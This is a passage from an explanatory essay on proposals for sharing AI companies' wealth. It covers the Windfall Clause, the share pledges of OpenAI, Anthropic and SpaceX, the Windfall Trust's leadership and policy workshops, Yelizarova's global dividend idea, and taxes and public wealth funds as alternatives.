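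The foundation now has a stake in any success, whereas under the cap it would have received little unless investors made enormous returns. But it has given up a great deal in the most extreme outcomes, which the cap was meant for, because it would have received all the profits once every investor had reached the cap. The change also shows that a company can later undo promises it has written into its own structure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the conversion and let it go ahead.

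In the more recent *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic says it will commit 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approve. The board may, but need not, add 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. If each increase is measured from the previous one, a tenfold rise in value would allow five additions and bring the fund to 15%. If each is measured from the original baseline, the same rise would allow 18 additions and bring the fund to 41%.

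Anthropic suggests that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, and gives harm to workers from AI as an example of a problem the fund could address. The fund will not use its shares for lobbying or political giving. Anthropic chose to make it a wholly owned limited liability company so that it could switch between forms of giving. A nonprofit foundation would have to spend a minimum fraction of its assets every year and make its tax filings public, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Until the fund gives its shares away, Anthropic controls them, and no outside distributor can demand them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to donate 80% of their own wealth, but those pledges do not bind the company.

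Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, plans to give shares directly to individuals. In October 2026 Musk promised one SpaceX share to every child in America. Goswami (2026), in *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children*, valued the gift at about $10.8 billion, or roughly 1% of Musk's holding. In November SpaceX (2026) pledged one newly issued share to every "currently active" Trump Account, a tax-advantaged investment account for American children, and said Musk would match it.

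There are nearly 70 million such accounts. Lin (2026) calculated in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* that two shares for each would be worth almost $18 billion, or about $255 per child. SpaceX has not said whether accounts that parents have yet to claim will count as active. It plans to transfer its shares in December, but Musk cannot transfer his until June 2027, when a restriction on selling them ends. Musk has also promised another share every year without explaining how that would work.

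| Pledge | What the company or donor gives | When | Who controls it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (2020 brackets) | 1% to 50% of profits within each bracket above 0.1% of GWP | Each year that profits are high enough | A distributor | The distributor |
| OpenAI | About 26% of the company, plus a warrant | October 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation, which also appoints the company's directors | The foundation, or state attorneys general acting for the charity |
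| Anthropic | 5% of its shares, with possible additions | After stockholders approve | Anthropic | Probably only Anthropic's stockholders |
| SpaceX and Musk | One share each per eligible account | December 2026 and June 2027 | The donors until the transfer, then the children's families | Perhaps nobody before the transfer |

Only OpenAI's foundation has received its shares, and at the time the foundation and the company had mostly the same directors. Once the children receive their SpaceX shares, they will own them outright, so nobody will need to enforce that promise. But the two gifts together amount to only about 1% of SpaceX and, unlike the Windfall Clause, exclude everyone outside the United States.

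### How payment in shares works

A company that pays in shares usually creates new ones, so it spends no cash. If it has 95 million shares and gives 5 million new ones to a distributor, the distributor owns 5% of the company and everyone else's stake shrinks by a twentieth. The distributor receives its part of any dividends and can eventually sell its shares. SpaceX's half of its gift will dilute existing shareholders by about 0.5%, and since Musk owns roughly 45% of the company, he will bear nearly half of that cost, as Lin notes.

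Shares are harder to evade than a payment from profits because their value does not depend on one year's accounts. Spending on worthwhile research lowers that year's profit, and so the payment under the Clause, but it makes the company and the distributor's shares more valuable. Directors would owe the distributor the same duties as other shareholders. There is a precedent in Google, which gave 1% of its shares to its charitable arm when it went public.

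A company could still reduce the distributor's stake by issuing many new shares to others. O'Keefe and colleagues would make the distributor's shares non-voting, so it could not vote against new issues. But the contract could entitle it to extra shares whenever the company issued more.

A fixed stake also lacks the rising rates of the Clause's 2020 brackets. Ignoring tax, a 5% stake in a company gives a claim to more than the Clause would collect until profits reach about 1.3% of GWP, and to less above that. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% is worth more than the Clause until profits reach about 13% of GWP, a level that *The Windfall Clause* (2020) treats as hard to imagine. Anthropic's possible additions and OpenAI's warrant would increase the stakes as the companies grow, somewhat as the brackets raise the Clause's rates as profits grow.

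A company gives up the shares even if a windfall never comes. O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to prefer the Clause for that reason, since it would require large payments only in the unlikely event of a windfall. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have all chosen shares anyway, but each also chose the recipient.

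## The Windfall Trust: its leaders, and its move from a global fund to policy work

A company that signed the Windfall Clause would pay an outside distributor instead of choosing the recipients itself. O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three kinds of distributor and said signatories might use one, all three, a hybrid or something else. One of these proposals developed into the organisation now called the Windfall Trust, though its current work is policy research and workshops.

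### Three sketches of a distributor

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would be a panel of experts in fields such as public health, economics and psychology, who would give grants to the most cost-effective projects they could find. Because the panel would control huge sums, governments and companies would have good reason to bribe or pressure its members. O'Keefe and colleagues would recruit members from different countries, require several of them to approve each grant, and forbid them to approve grants that mainly benefit their own country. Votes could be anonymous, so that anyone who bribed a member would struggle to check how that member voted. The fund could also cap what one grant or one country receives, to limit the damage from a single corrupt member.

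Such a fund would send most of its money to the poorest countries, where a dollar does the most good, and people elsewhere might object to getting nothing. The paper suggests setting aside an amount for every country, perhaps in proportion to its population. That would make the fund easier to defend politically but less effective per dollar.

The Windfall Trust sketch avoids these choices by making every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. Trustees could pay the money out or invest it for future beneficiaries. To guard against seizure, companies could pay into several trusts in different countries and stop paying any that a government had taken over. Beneficiaries could also hold trustees to their legal duties, as in an ordinary trust. This last safeguard looks weak unless courts let many people sue together, because each share would be too small to justify hiring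 a lawyer. In the 2020 report's example of a $488.12 billion payment in 2060, equal shares would come to about $49 each if the world then had 10 billion people.

The trust could also offer to buy the company or its assets, which would return some of the donated money to shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues mention this as an attraction for companies, but it is also a risk, because trustees friendly to the company might pay too much. The authors left for later whether such a trust could count as a charity and how anyone would administer one with billions of beneficiaries.

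The AI for Good Fund would spend its money on AI projects that serve the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets on matters such as poverty, hunger and health. An oversight body would fund specialised teams, called pods, for areas such as health or infrastructure, and could close those that performed badly. Its board might include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives. The body could give money only to pods, which would spend it independently. O'Keefe and colleagues also expected less interference because the fund would work towards goals that governments already share. But AI companies could gain influence, since they might sit on the board and supply AI systems instead of cash. The fund would therefore accept AI systems only when a pod asked for them.

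### From a sketch to a nonprofit

Anna Yelizarova developed the trust idea at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. Her undated staff biography there, *Anna Yelizarova*, describes her as special projects lead and the leader of "the Windfall Trust initiative". In *Windfall Trust*, an early talk for the Foresight Institute, she listed legal forms that needed more study, including a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust, a Singapore company limited by guarantee and a waqf, which is a perpetual endowment under Islamic law. She expected a prototype to take a year and cost "around 100k" if lawyers worked for free, and a more sophisticated version to take more than five years. The prototype could pass charitable donations to people in need even if no AI company ever earned a windfall.

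As in the 2020 sketch, everyone born on earth would be entitled to a share of the fund. But according to Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*, payments would now start with the poorest people and gradually establish a minimum income for all. This would do much more for those who need it, since the $488.12 billion in the earlier example would give $488 to each of the poorest billion people. However, most people would own a share and receive nothing for a long time, so they would have less reason to defend the fund.

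By late 2024 the Institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit. Deven Ghelani of Policy in Practice, a British company that works on social security, attended one of the Trust's events and dates its founding to 2025. In *Navigating the social and economic implications of AI*, Ghelani (2026) names Adrian Brown as the Trust's chief executive.

Sources describe Brown's part in founding the Trust differently. IACC's *Adrian Brown*, a biography on an anti-corruption conference's website, calls him "Founder and Chief Executive Officer". CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast page from a Washington think tank, also calls him the founder, while Bloomberg CityLab's *Adrian Brown* calls him only chief executive. A note to Yelizarova's essay for the Trust describes her as a "founding researcher". These descriptions are compatible if she led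 the project inside the Institute and Brown set up the separate organisation, but none of them explains how the two roles were related.

Brown's background is in government reform rather than AI. He worked in the UK Cabinet Office and at the consultancies McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group, then spent a decade leading the Centre for Public Impact, a nonprofit that helps governments work better. It grew to about 70 staff. Deric Cheng, who writes the Trust's newsletter, is its director of research, according to the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How to Rebuild the Social Contract After AGI (with Deric Cheng)* (2026).

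Cheng calls the Trust a nonprofit on the newsletter's home page, as does IACC, but neither page lists the Trust's board, funders, budget or country of registration. The Trust's funding matters because AI companies take part in its events and could gain or lose a great deal from the policies it discusses.

### What the Trust does now

The Trust calls itself a "policy accelerator". It says it is not a think tank, according to London Futurists' *Windfall Trust and the Economic Singularity*. It collects policy ideas and brings officials together with economists, unions and AI companies to discuss them.

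The Trust publishes these ideas in the Windfall Policy Atlas, an online collection of proposals for governments. According to the Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, the collection covers scenarios from near-term job losses to a future in which human labour permanently loses its economic power. The Institute for the Future of Work's recommendation, *Windfall Policy Atlas*, mentions worker retraining and universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake in productive assets. The Trust offers the Atlas as a starting point for national plans. Its announcement does not rank the policies or indicate which ones the Trust prefers.

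In the workshops, participants imagine that it is 2030 and ask what governments should have done earlier. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* (2026) describes a scenario that more than 40 people discussed in Washington. In that scenario, economic growth has nearly doubled, but underemployment, which includes people who want more hours than they can get, has risen from 8% to 14%. The participants expected more unrest and thought retraining would not be enough. The Trust and two centres at the university ETH held a similar workshop in Zurich on Swiss jobs and public revenue, according to RegHorizon's *AI and the Swiss Economy*.

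The Trust worked with Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together, on another Washington workshop in July 2026. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* (2026) sets out a "Slow" scenario, in which insecure work spreads without raising the headline unemployment rate, and a "Fast" one, in which jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. The 46 participants looked for policies that would help in both. Many worried that their ideas were too small for the "Fast" scenario, according to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026). The Trust planned to publish a fuller report on the scenarios in the autumn of 2026.

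The UK minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, attended the event that Ghelani describes, along with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Some of the engineers there thought the 2030 scenario was too cautious. The Trust also wants to help write preparedness plans for individual countries, but neither Ghelani nor Partnership on AI reports that a government has adopted one.

A fund that belongs to all humanity plays no visible part in this work. Neither the Atlas announcement nor *Events Producer*, a Windfall Trust job advertisement that describes the organisation's mission and programmes, mentions one. One likely reason is that such a fund would have almost nothing to distribute, whereas advice to governments can be useful before any windfall arrives. Even if the four technology companies now above the 2020 threshold had all signed the Windfall Clause, they would together owe about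 $1.2 billion a year, or 14 cents for each person alive.

### A global dividend

Yelizarova's essay for the Trust returns to the original idea of a global fund, which she presents as one direction of her research. She proposes a global dividend, meaning regular payments to people in every country from a fund that holds part of the wealth created by AI. She thinks everyone has a legitimate claim to part of what AI systems earn, because the systems depend on public data, shared infrastructure and knowledge that people have built up over centuries. She therefore does not regard the payments as charity. She suggests that AI companies could get broad exemptions from copyright law if the public gets a living income in exchange.

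This argument does not obviously lead to equal shares. If people deserve payment because their writing helped to train AI, a prolific author should get more than someone who never went online, and much of the money would go to rich countries. The appeal to inherited knowledge is stronger, because nobody alive produced most of that knowledge and so nobody has an obvious claim to a larger share. Yelizarova also argues that AI may disrupt everyone's livelihood, wherever they live.

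Yelizarova draws on two existing schemes. Alaska uses oil revenue to pay each resident a yearly sum, typically $1,000 to $2,000, but the residents do not own the fund, and the state can cut the payments when its budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a Native American tribe, pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects these payments, and children's shares stay in trust until they grow up. Yelizarova prefers the tribe's model because it gives members a firmer legal claim.

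In both cases, however, a single government controls the source of the money and knows who its members are. A global fund would have neither advantage, and it would be far larger. Paying $1,000 a year to 8.2 billion people would cost $8.2 trillion, or nearly 7% of a gross world product of roughly $120 trillion. Under the 2020 brackets, a single signatory would need profits of about 20% of world output to owe that much. Yelizarova's answer is to start small, with the poorest communities. She adds that modest payments would go further if AI made goods much cheaper.

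People can also lose the value of a legal claim by selling it too soon. After the fall of the Soviet Union, Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many needed cash and did not understand what the vouchers were worth, so they sold them cheaply, and a few buyers became very rich. Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme, which Yelizarova attributes to public education and a more stable economy. A fund could avoid the problem by never letting people sell their shares, but they would have only an income and no capital to draw on in an emergency.

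Yelizarova thinks the Clause would need much stronger enforcement before it could pay for a dividend, so she considers other sources of money. One is company shares, which she suggests in place of a profit pledge. But public bodies would have trouble choosing which shares to buy, because the gains from AI may be spread among developers, chipmakers, cloud providers and ordinary businesses that quietly replace their workers.

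Another option is to charge the businesses that use AI. Developers would require any large company that automated away much of its workforce to pay into a global fund, as a condition of access to their best systems. Yelizarova concedes that this depends on developers cooperating. A developer that dropped the charge would attract its rivals' customers, and a business could avoid it by running a freely downloadable model. The charge also wouldn't apply to a new company that had never employed many people, even if it drove older competitors out of business.

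Governments could instead tax capital income or the productivity gains from AI, and send part of the proceeds to an international fund. Yelizarova accepts that they would find this hard to coordinate, but expects a crisis to change their incentives. She points out that public pensions and labour laws followed the upheaval of industrialisation, and that 44 countries designed the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in 1944, after depression and war. These examples support preparing a plan in advance, but they are weaker evidence that governments would pay for a global dividend, because pensions went to each country's own people and the two institutions lend to governments, not individuals.

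### Taxes and public wealth funds

Unlike a voluntary promise, a tax applies to companies that would never sign a Clause, and to any new company that a signatory's staff might leave to start. Elected representatives set the rate and decide how to spend the money, and voters can remove them. Under a Clause, the companies would help design the terms and the body that distributes the money, and most of the people affected would have no vote. O'Keefe and colleagues consider it a strength that their proposal does not need government action at first, but they also describe themselves as "thoroughly supportive of public solutions".

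Companies could shift or hide profits to avoid a tax, as they could under the Clause. Yelizarova observes that governments already collect company taxes poorly and rely heavily on taxing wages. If AI replaced many workers, revenue would fall just as more people needed help. Participants at Ghelani's event agreed that the tax system had to change but not on how. They did favour taxes on consumption, land and inheritance over taxes on work. The US-focused groups at the July workshop supported taxing wealth from AI but also didn't agree on a mechanism.

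The money can also be spent without a special fund. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax policies, favours a negative income tax, under which the tax office pays people whose income is below a set level. If that level were $20,000 and the tax office paid 50% of the shortfall, someone with no income would receive $10,000, and someone earning $10,000 would receive $5,000. This directs help to people who have lost their jobs, and nobody has to guess which companies will grow rich.

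The harder problem is that tax revenue mostly stays in the country that collects it. Yelizarova cites an estimate from the accountancy firm PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, of which only $1.7 trillion, or 11%, would reach poorer countries other than China. The governments that most need the new wealth would therefore be unable to tax the bulk of it. "Getting governments to tax powerful domestic industries is hard," she writes, and getting multinational companies to contribute worldwide is harder. At the July workshop, the better-supported ideas for the rest of the world included local AI models, procurement rules and a stronger voice for workers, but none of those that Partnership on AI lists would send money abroad.

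Public wealth funds have the same limit. OpenAI proposed one in a policy paper on 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would invest in both AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns to citizens, according to a passage Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. Investing in a broad range of companies partly solves Yelizarova's problem of not knowing where the profits will go. But the paper does not specify who would provide the initial money, and only citizens would benefit. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the paper's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

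OpenAI has talked with the White House about donating between 1% and 5% of the company, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, which relays reporting by the *Financial Times*. No final terms had been agreed. At the company's October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, a 5% stake would be worth $25 billion, or about $74 for each American, which would return a few dollars a year. The company's value would have to grow enormously before the stake could replace anyone's wages.

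Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has separately suggested a much larger scheme, in which companies above a certain size would give a fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. If a company issued new shares for this purpose and the fund kept them all, the fund would own about 22% of the company after ten years and more than half after 28. Altman's scheme would also serve one country, as would the National AI Dividend Fund that a British member of parliament proposed in *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026).

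### Who controls the AI

All these schemes share out money and mostly leave companies free to decide what to build, how safe to make it and who may use it. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge a related objection from Haydn Belfield, that the Clause does nothing about monopoly power. Suppose a service costs $10 to provide and a monopolist charges $15. A customer who values it at $20 still buys it, but pays $5 more than it costs to provide. A customer willing to pay only $12 goes without. The Clause could return part of the extra $5 to the public, but the second customer would still not have the service. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend using competition law to address this problem.

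In its paper, OpenAI also warns against concentrated control and proposes giving people everywhere access to useful AI as a remedy. Access lets people benefit from a system but gives them no say over how the developer trains it or when it is safe to release. Shares can carry votes, but a fund with 5% of a company would lose any vote in which all the other owners opposed it, and the non-voting shares that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed would give a distributor no say.

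Altman's levy could eventually give a fund a majority stake, and with it real control. The government behind the fund would then own the companies it was supposed to regulate, and strict safety rules might reduce its income. Some US participants in the July workshop opposed government stakes in leading AI companies. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* criticises even the smaller stake, calling the incentives perverse and arguing that 5% is either based on hype or far too little to cover the damage. Digital Watch's *AI industrial policy questions control over power, wealth and governance* adds that companies that help write the rules may end up with rules that keep out smaller competitors.

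Yelizarova acknowledges that her proposal assumes a future in which a few companies and countries take most of the gains, and notes that others hope to prevent this through competition law, publicly owned AI infrastructure or slower development. Sharing the gains can conflict with preventing their concentration. If millions of people lived on dividends from a few dominant companies, breaking up those companies could reduce people's income and give them a reason to vote against it.
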